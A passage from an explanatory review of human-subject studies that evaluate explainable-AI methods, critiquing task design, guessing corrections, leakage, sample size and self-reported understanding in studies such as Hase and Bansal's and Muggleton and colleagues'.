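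Verification questions are easy to score, but someone who guesses will get about half of them right. People may also favour one of the two answers. In *See What I Mean?*, 455 people judged heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of a picture that influenced a model. They were right 51% of the time on average. They gave a positive answer to 70% of the items that called for one, but also to 67% of those that did not, so they could barely tell the two apart. If every item had called for a positive answer, they would have appeared 70% accurate.

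The number of options affects the score too. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) tested the same set of models with a simulation task that had five options and a forced-choice task that had two. The best model scored 83% on the first and a different model scored 82% on the second. Guessing would produce 20% and 50%. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and divides the rest by the most that anyone could gain over it:

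(0.83 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.79 and (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

After this correction, the scores are no longer close. The researchers still preferred the two-option task because its results varied less and identified a best model more clearly. That makes the task convenient for choosing a model, but a test can give consistent results without measuring comprehension.

(Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a forced choice in which people pick the better of two explanations. It has no correct answer, so it measures plausibility.)

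### Naming the concept

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) asked people to name the concept that a set of rules expressed. The rules defined family relations in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, but each relation was labelled only "p". For example, p holds between X and Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. The 78 participants studied cognitive science and had taken a Prolog course. For each of four relations, they answered seven questions about particular pairs of people and were asked to suggest a meaningful name for p. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of seven, with the number of students in brackets, and omits the few who offered no name.

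| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Students who named it incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) |

Students who found the right name did significantly better on all four relations. A student who realises that p means "grandparent" can answer from what she knows about families instead of tracing the rules. But she might also work out the name from her answers, as Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge. They told randomly chosen students to think of a name before answering the questions, and this didn't help. That is some evidence against the idea that names produce the right answers, although students who were told to look for a name didn't necessarily find it.

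A wrong name doesn't prove that someone failed to understand the rules. Most students misnamed the grandfather relation, yet they still answered about five of the seven questions correctly. Names are also hard to mark. "Parent of parent" is clearly right and "grandson" is too narrow, but one student wrote that X and Y were connected through a node between them, which is true but doesn't mention family. The test also works only for rules that express a concept people already have, so it wouldn't work for the bank's formula, because people have no word for the applicants it rejects.

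### Ultra-strong machine learning

Muggleton and colleagues wanted to test a standard that the AI pioneer Donald Michie set in 1988. Michie called a learning program weak if its predictions improve as it receives more data. A strong program must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong program must teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that this standard makes the quality of an explanation an empirical question, because researchers have to check whether people can use it.

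Michie's standard had gone untested for thirty years, and Muggleton and colleagues thought this was because nobody had a workable definition of comprehension. Their definition, taken from reading tests for schoolchildren, is that a set of rules is comprehensible to the extent that people can use the rules to classify new cases accurately after studying them briefly and without seeing them again. The last condition requires people to remember the rules, which Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition does not. The experiment on family relations did not strictly meet this condition, because students saw the rules again when the questions began.

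Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, expressed the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after learning from examples alone.

An explanation helps if its effect is above zero and harms if it is below. Suppose that people who see only past loan decisions correctly predict 60% of new ones, and that people who also see an explanation correctly predict 55%. The explanation has an effect of −5 percentage points, even if everyone who read it found it clear.

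In their main trial, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemistry problem, so that students couldn't use their knowledge of families. One group of 22 studied examples and tried to find the rules. The researchers excluded the one student who succeeded, and the other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After seeing the rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task instead, to equalise time and effort, then saw the program's rules and averaged 4.33.

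Leaving out the successful student made little difference. That student scored 7 both times and would have raised the averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3. Practice is a more serious concern, because the first group had already taken a similar test before they saw the rules. Comparing the second group's score with the first group's initial score avoids this problem and still shows a large improvement of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions.

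Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It meets Michie's standard, but that standard is easier to meet than its name suggests. The students knew Prolog and received a complete and correct answer to a problem that nearly all of them had failed to solve. No group saw rules written by a teacher, so the trial cannot show whether the program explained the concept well or only adequately.

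### When explanations did harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used a game to look for both helpful and harmful explanations. They began with noughts and crosses, but in three trials the explanations had no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to those in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

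Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then practised on nine more and learned which moves were right. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that a program had learned. Finally, everyone chose moves in 15 positions that were rotated or flipped versions of the first set. The researchers recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 58 whose initial scores were close to the average, 29 in each group.

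The effect depended on how many moves it took to win:

- *One move.* The explanations made no detectable difference. Seeing a winning move is as easy as applying a rule about it.
- *Two moves.* People with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028). The rule was to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one.
- *Three moves.* The two groups started level, but the people who saw explanations got worse (p = 0.005). The rule told them to make one threat in such a way that they could later create two.

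Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. A person who remembers half of the rule for three-move wins may make a threat at the wrong moment and do worse than if she had trusted her own judgement. Participants' accounts of their moves fit this idea. Nobody described the strategy for three-move wins well, and play was more accurate when accounts covered more of the rule.

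The evidence for the window is weaker than the evidence of harm. The researchers used the written answers from this same experiment to estimate how much of a rule people could absorb, and then observed that the three-move rule exceeded that limit. A proper test would set the limit beforehand and use it to predict what happens with new rules.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, came closer to this. They taught people to merge two ordered rows of fruit by weight, using a balance, and to sort an unordered row. Their theory predicted that explanations of merging wouldn't help, because the program's rules were no easier to follow than an unaided solution. They recruited 124 people and analysed the results of 79 who scored close to average on a reasoning test. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for merging or sorting,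 but people sorted better if they had learned to merge first (p = 0.001).

The result for merging agrees with the prediction, but it is also consistent with a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. With about 40 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Cohen's d was about 0.63 or more. Later work has not shown that explanations generally improve on learning alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which explanations written by language models gave people no advantage.

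### Explanations that give away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the simulation task, people see a case and an explanation of the model's decision, then say what the decision was. Many explanations make this trivial by revealing the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, "With $14,000 in the account, you would have received the loan" implies that the applicant was refused. LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, usually comes with the predicted probability.

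*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that an explanation can be good even if it leaks the model's output. A refused applicant, for example, needs to know that she was refused. But if a study participant reads the output off the explanation, her correct answer doesn't show that she understands the model.

The simplest remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others, with the explanations hidden during the test. Correct answers must then come from something participants learned about the model. Hase and Bansal did this in their simulation task and noted that three earlier studies had explained and tested the same cases. In their counterfactual task, they left the explanations on the screen because these described the original case, while the question was about an edited one. They made sure that the edit had a 50% chance of changing the model's output, so knowing the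 original output did not help participants predict the new one.

Separating the cases isn't always possible, particularly when each explanation applies only to the case it came with. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* proposes a calculation for these situations. It subtracts the accuracy that the predictor (a person or a program) achieves with the input alone. It then groups the cases by whether the explanation alone reveals the output, averages the gain within each group and gives the two groups equal weight.

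Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and 20 do not, and that accuracy without explanations is 60% in both groups. Accuracy rises to 100% with the leaking explanations and to 65% with the others. The ordinary average gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points. The adjusted gain is (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5 points, which is still far more than the 5 points gained without leakage. Those 5 points are also only one extra correct answer, 13 out of 20 instead of 12. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) makes a similar objection, that frequent leakage can overwhelm the adjustment. Reporting the gain without leakage separately, along with the number of cases, would be more informative.

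### Testing the same people before and after

Hase and Bansal wanted to isolate how much explanations add to what people can learn from examples. Their simulation task had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 cases with the true answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
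4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

The counterfactual task also had one round without explanations and one with them. In both tasks, the researchers chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so anyone who always predicted the true answer would score 50%. They also required an answer for every case. Otherwise, a method whose explanations applied to only a few cases could look good because people skipped the rest.

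One model classified excerpts from film reviews as favourable or not, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and Anchor, the rule-finding method that Cau and Spano also used. The Prototype method showed the most similar stored case. The Decision Boundary method showed a series of edits that led to the opposite prediction, and the Composite method combined the other four. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

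The table shows the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The last two columns regroup the same answers by task. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Method | Income records | Film reviews | Simulation | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8* | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
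| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6* |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME helped people predict the income model and that Prototype helped with counterfactual questions. Even this may be too generous, because the two significant results have p-values of 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the table's 20 comparisons. But the margins of error are so wide that most of the methods could be moderately useful, and Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

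They also attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. But by then participants had studied the 16 examples twice and were seeing the test cases for the second time. A group that repeated every step without explanations would have shown how much practice raised accuracy or tiredness lowered it. Accuracy on the income records rose by an average of 4.7 points across the five methods, and some of that gain may come from practice. LIME's larger gain is harder to explain this way.

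One case suggests why explanations often failed. The model had rated a review as favourable, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, and participants had to say whether the rating would change. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it could not help them once the word was gone. Across all the methods, participants who had seen the explanations answered this question correctly only 7 times out of 13.

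More recent studies have applied these tests to language models that explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's two rounds, with both people and language models as predictors. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual task. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

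In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), five other language models predicted the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more accurately when given its explanations, with accuracy rising from 72.5% to 82.05%. The explanations removed about 35% of the error, which gives a δ of 0.65 by Dhurandhar and colleagues' measure. However, a language model's ability to use an explanation may be a poor guide to whether a person can use it.

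### How many participants are enough?

Most of these uncertain results come from small samples. Suppose that two groups of 100 people each answer one question about a model. Of those who see only examples, 62% answer correctly, and of those who also see an explanation, 71% do. The difference is 9 points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 100) = 0.13,

or 13 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22, so the experimenter can't tell whether the explanation helped.

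The chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.09² ≈ 430,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 to 80% power. With 100 people in each group, the power is only about 27%, so nearly three out of four such experiments would miss a real difference of 9 points. The experiments that did detect it would exaggerate it, because a difference has to be about 13 points before it becomes significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will come away thinking that the explanation works better than it does.

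Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because some people do well on everything. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten answers provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones. The experimenter would then need about 120 people in each group instead of 430, so 43 people answering ten questions each would be too few. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling whole participants and whole test cases when they calculated their margins of error, instead of treating 2,166 answers as independent.

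### Controls, exclusions and timing

If one group studies examples while another studies the same examples with explanations, the second group has more to read and will probably spend longer on the task. A larger sample won't correct for this. Muggleton and colleagues used an unrelated task to equalise time. Another option is to give the control group text of the same length with no information about how the model works. To test whether a program's explanations are good, and not just better than none, researchers also need a group that reads explanations written by a person.

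Excluding participants can bias a comparison if the exclusions depend on the explanation. Ai and colleagues selected players for the Island Game by their scores before training, which limits the results to people with average initial ability but shouldn't favour either group. Hase and Bansal used a screening test that partly checked whether participants understood the kind of explanation they would see. It removed only two people, so the effect is probably small. If such a test removed half the participants assigned to a confusing method, though, the method would look much better than it is, because only the people who could follow it would remain.

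Researchers can guard against choosing such rules to suit the results by preregistering the experiment, which means publishing their hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and main analysis before collecting data. This matters most when an experiment offers many ways to find an effect. The Island Game had three types of position, and Hase and Bansal could group answers by data set or by task. In a preregistered plan, researchers would state which comparison was the main test and which were exploratory.

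The timing of the test also determines what it measures. Muggleton and colleagues' main trial took about 20 minutes, so students needed to remember the rules for only a short time. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from 16 examples even until the next round. A loan officer who will work with a model for a year needs knowledge that lasts, and a second test a week or a month later would show whether she has it. But an applicant who receives a letter can consult it while she decides what to do, so a test that hides the explanation would measure memory she doesn't need.

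## Do people know whether they have understood?

Testing comprehension takes careful questions and many participants, but asking people whether they understood takes one line at the end of a survey. Self-reports can replace a test only if people who have misunderstood an explanation can tell that they have. The loan applicant who wrongly concluded from the bank's rule that $6,000 in her account would be enough did not feel confused, and she would probably have rated the explanation highly.

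### Two common questionnaires

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale, which has ten statements rated on the same five-point scale. They use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps a particular user understand causes.

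| | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about understanding | From the explanation, I understand how the tool works. | I found the explanations helped me to understand causality. |
| A statement about content | This explanation has sufficient detail. | I did not find inconsistencies between explanations. |
| A statement about use | This explanation is useful to my goals. | I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner. |
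| Score | Sum of the answers, from 8 to 40 | Sum of the answers divided by 50, from 0.20 to 1 |

In Holzinger and colleagues' example, a doctor used their ten-statement questionnaire to rate an established tool for estimating the risk of heart disease. The answers added up to 43 out of 50, a score of 0.86. That doesn't mean the doctor understood 86% of the explanation. Answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.60 and answering "agree" throughout gives 0.80, because agreement always counts in the explanation's favour. The System Usability Scale, the older questionnaire on which they modelled theirs, mixes favourable and unfavourable statements and has a known average for comparison. A lay user would also struggle to judge some of the statements, such as whether the data included all the relevant causes.

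Neither scale has much evidence behind it. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of, for example, how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the p-value was only a little below 0.08. The published form cannot produce an average of 42.75, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used but not validated by the standards of psychological testing. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) mentions only one small pilot study, in medicine, for the System Causability Scale. Researchers still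 use that scale. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave it to 12 people with expertise in skin disease and 104 people who had played blackjack with a model's advice.

Asking people to rate more statements may not help much, because they may be recording one general impression several times. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that explanations rated highly for completeness also tended to be rated highly for consistency, trust and overall satisfaction.

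Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to better understanding. They also discuss separate ways of finding out what users think a system does, and they do not propose satisfaction as a replacement for tests.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

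People usually know at once whether they have remembered a capital city, but it is much less clear to them when an explanation is complete. They may also mistake being able to name a zipper's parts for knowing how those parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that "how does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks this while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The first statement of the satisfaction scale has the same ambiguity, so two people who agree with it may be claiming different things.

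In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had seen explanations of a model. Participants imagined lending money through an online platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the default risk a random forest had predicted from seven features. Red or blue shading in the cells showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP.

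Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. The crowd workers first spent five minutes with the predictions and no explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, described in writing how the model behaved, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how much each value contributed and how the features interacted.

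| Average rating after | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the crowd workers' ratings of their own understanding. By the end, 72% of the workers and 63% of the moderated group had lowered their rating by at least one point from the one they gave after exploring the explanations. The workers' final ratings were lower than those they gave before seeing any explanation.

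They had reason to, because the moderated group answered on average only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the workers 2.66, when guessing would have produced 1.86. After the standard correction for guessing, these scores are 16% and 13%.

The moderated group became less confident while writing, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had. The workers had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. Writing and answering the questions had little effect on the workers' ratings, which dropped only when they saw their results.

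The size of the illusion is harder to determine. Six of the eight questions required participants to place a risk in one of five bands, so a person could do badly on them and still deserve a 4 for knowing which features mattered most. A disappointing result may also have pushed some ratings too low. Participants already rated themselves at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions, and nobody went through the later stages without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether SHAP created the overconfidence or only added to it.

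A more recent study of science videos, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), found that the viewers who knew least overestimated themselves most. Among viewers in the lower half of the test scores, belief in their own understanding did not correlate significantly with knowledge. Part of this pattern is probably statistical, because a group selected for low scores includes some people who were unlucky on the test, and their ratings will look too high for their scores. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* makes this point about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the similar finding that people with little skill overestimate their abilities, and notes that researchers disagree about how much it explains. Chromik and colleagues' main comparison avoids the problem because it follows the ratings of everyone who took part.

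### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no new information. It is like the placebo that medical researchers give some patients to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of being treated. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, trace the idea of placebo explanations to Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019), placebo explanations increased trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, just as real ones did.

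Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people in the United States to decide when imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each choice. A third of them received no explanation, a third received a placebo explanation, and a third received a real one. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebo was only that claiming at 70 would bring the greatest benefit. The real explanation was that people with a long life ahead should claim later because their monthly payments will be larger.

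Everyone then worked through ten more scenarios without explanations. The average error was 2.52 years for people who had seen real explanations, 3.05 for those who had seen placebos and 2.87 for those who had seen neither. The group that had seen real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025) but not significantly better than the group that had seen neither (p = 0.07), although it earned larger bonuses for accuracy than both. Yet the real-explanation and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

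That result is weaker evidence about understanding than it might appear, because two of the three statements used for the rating were about enjoying the program. On statements about whether the explanations had helped, people rated real explanations somewhat higher than placebos. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the researchers could not show that the ratings were equal either. The placebos also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. People can sometimes recognise an empty explanation. Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that confidence differed significantly between people who saw meaningful heatmaps and those who saw meaningless ones.

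Without a placebo, an increase in self-reported understanding is hard to interpret. The 213 participants in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) felt that they understood an egg-cooking system better when it came with an explanation, and the format (a picture, a set of rules or ordinary prose) made no difference. They may have learned equally from all three, or they may have been responding simply to being given an explanation.

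### Preferring the less helpful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right three times out of four. Its explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

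In the first experiment, 183 people who knew the true fat content predicted the AI's decision. Buçinca and colleagues call this simulation task a proxy task because it stands in for real use. In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and saw both kinds of explanation, one after the other.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
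|---|---|---|
| More trusted | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People preferred the photographs when they had to predict the AI, but preferred the ingredients when they made their own decisions, even though they overruled the AI's mistakes less often with the ingredients. Someone who had run only the first experiment would have expected users to want photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people predicting the AI had to study the explanations and so favoured the less demanding kind, while people making their own decisions could skip the ingredients and trust the AI. Eleven other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and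 eight of them preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them consider the explanations more carefully.

The preference for ingredients cost people little overall. They were right slightly more often with ingredients when the AI was right (81% against 78%), so with an AI that is right three times out of four,

photographs: 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74% and ingredients: 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 = 73%.

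The harm was confined to the AI's mistakes, though in medicine or lending those may be the cases that matter most.

The experiment is also stronger evidence against ratings of trust and preference than against ratings of understanding. People felt that they understood the recommendations about equally well with either kind of explanation. With explanations, they rated their understanding higher than without (3.84 against 3.67 out of 5) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%), so the ratings changed in the same direction as performance.

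### When ratings and scores agree

Ratings of effort are probably more reliable than ratings of understanding, because people can tell when a task is hard but may be unaware of their mistakes. Among Lage and colleagues' paid workers, ratings of effort largely followed response times.

In the Social Security experiment, people who made larger errors gave lower ratings to the practice session (a correlation of −0.39) and to the helpfulness of the explanations (−0.32), but not to the program itself (−0.07). Even the strongest of these correlations means that errors and ratings shared only about 15% of their variation. Participants had also seen the size of their error after every test question, so their ratings may reflect their results more than any independent sense of having understood.

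Baer and colleagues gave 200 people no such feedback during the test. Participants looked at line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, with a highlight meant to show the part it had used. One class had a peak in that part and the other had a valley. For some people the highlight was in exactly the right place, and for others it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant part. After 20 practice charts, participants predicted the class of 20 more and then rated the explanations on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale.

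Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct highlights and 52.5% with the least correct, when guessing would produce 50%. Ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who had fully correct explanations. This is worrying, because users outside an experiment rarely know whether an explanation is correct. But the missing correlation doesn't prove that the other participants misjudged themselves. If everyone in a group guesses on 20 questions, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

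√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11.

It was 0.125 in the group with the least correct highlights, so there were hardly any real differences in understanding for the ratings to reflect. It was 0.24 in the group with fully correct highlights, because some people had worked out how to predict the AI and others had not.

The test scores were also an imperfect measure of understanding. Some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used, and only 14 of the 51 who saw fully correct highlights named the right pattern. A person who rates her understanding as low may do so because she can't put the rule into words.

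Comparing averages reveals even less about how accurately people judge their own understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), 271 people scored 0.72 out of 1 on average on questions about recommendations for groups, and rated their own understanding at 5.51 out of 7 on average. Nobody knows which rating a score of 0.72 deserves, so the fact that 5.51 is 79% of 7 doesn't mean they overestimated themselves by 7 percentage points.

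Users' ratings are sometimes more informative than a comprehension test. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, asked 18 computer science students to use a website that explains the inner workings of a language model. Even the novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, so the scores could hardly distinguish good pages from bad ones. But the students rated one of the three pages significantly lower and found its heatmap particularly awkward to use.

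### What self-report can measure

Self-report is the natural way to learn about a person's own opinion or experience, such as how plausible an explanation seemed, whether it was tiring to read, and whether it dealt with what they wanted to know. A designer can use the answers to find a confusing page without assuming that people understood the pages they liked.

Perceived understanding is worth measuring too, as long as researchers also test what people understood. The experiment in *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) measures the two separately. Participants answer two multiple-choice questions after the explanation disappears. They then rate whether they understood it, how much mental effort it took and how natural the order of the information felt. The order of the questions matters because a difficult test may change the ratings that follow it.

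To find out whether people overestimate their understanding, researchers need to measure perceived and actual understanding in the same units. They could ask a participant how many of eight questions she expects to answer correctly. If she says six and gets three, she has overestimated herself by three, and the researchers don't have to decide what test score a 5 on a seven-point scale corresponds to. Chromik and colleagues used a similar measure, a confidence rating for each answer. The crowd workers were more confident on average than the moderated group, even though their predictions were further from the model's.

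This overconfidence has consequences outside the laboratory. An applicant who wrongly believes she understands why a bank refused her may save until she has $6,000 and be refused again. If she knew she didn't understand, she could ask the bank for a better explanation.

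## Which kinds of explanation do lay users understand?

Ratings alone can't show which forms of explanation people understand, so researchers have tested the forms, mostly on lay users, who have no training in machine learning or in the model's subject. No form has done best on every test. People can usually read off the information an explanation contains, but they are much worse at using it to predict the model's next decision, and they often draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't support.

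### Rules and weights

Earlier studies comparing rules and weights had conflicting results. In the Anchors study, rules helped people predict a model more precisely and with less effort, while Hase and Bansal measured their largest gain with the weights from LIME. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both forms on the same models and investigated how people read them.

One of their neural networks classified wines as high or low quality from their chemistry, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from their appearance. Each used six features. The networks were too complicated to show, so participants saw a simpler surrogate, either a decision tree (the rules) or a table of numbers to multiply the features by (the weights). A third group saw a mixture of the two. The researchers chose the cases so that the surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of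 them.

The 340 participants came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Another 300 people failed a short comprehension test after the tutorial and could not continue, so the results describe only the people who passed, about half of those who tried. Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. In 40 more cases, they changed one feature to try to reverse the network's decision. They could see the explanation for some cases and had to remember it for others. The table gives the three significant differences between the forms of explanation.

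| Task | Subject | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation on screen | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the decision | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. People who had seen rules did much worse from memory than with the tree in front of them (63.9% versus 74.8% for wine, and 63.9% versus 78.7% for mushrooms). People who had seen weights did about equally well either way. Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to absorb. But participants also learned from seeing the right answers, and the study had no group without explanations, so some of those who saw weights may have relied on the feedback and ignored the weights.

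Neither form was better for both subjects, perhaps because each suited one of the networks. With weights, a feature always changes the output in the same direction and by the same amount per unit. That described the wine network fairly well, but the mushroom network had more complicated relationships, which a tree can capture more easily. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree. Making the explanations more complex (three-level trees instead of two-level ones, or six weights instead of three) had no significant effect.

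The low scores for reversing a decision are weaker evidence of poor comprehension than they seem, because an attempt counted as correct only if it changed the network's own decision. A tree can agree with a network on nearly all the available cases and still have its thresholds in the wrong places, so a participant could follow a rule perfectly, move the alcohol content just past the threshold and fail. People using rules made smaller changes, probably because they were aiming for the threshold. Their score of 26.8% therefore reflects the tree's poor faithfulness as well as any difficulty in reading it.

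### How people read them

Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while working with both forms. They identified seven strategies, three for predicting an output and four for reversing it.

Some students who were given weights did the multiplication and addition roughly, skipping the small terms. Others ignored the numbers, remembered only which features counted for or against an output, and judged by eye whether those features were high or low. Students who were given a decision tree followed its branches from the top. When they had to do this from memory, they sometimes recalled the wrong threshold or forgot which feature came next.

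When students used weights to reverse a decision, they either calculated the change they needed, as one can with the bank's formula, or adjusted an influential feature until the change felt large enough. With a tree, they moved a feature across one of the thresholds, usually the first or last on the path. With either form, some repeated a change they had made in an earlier case.

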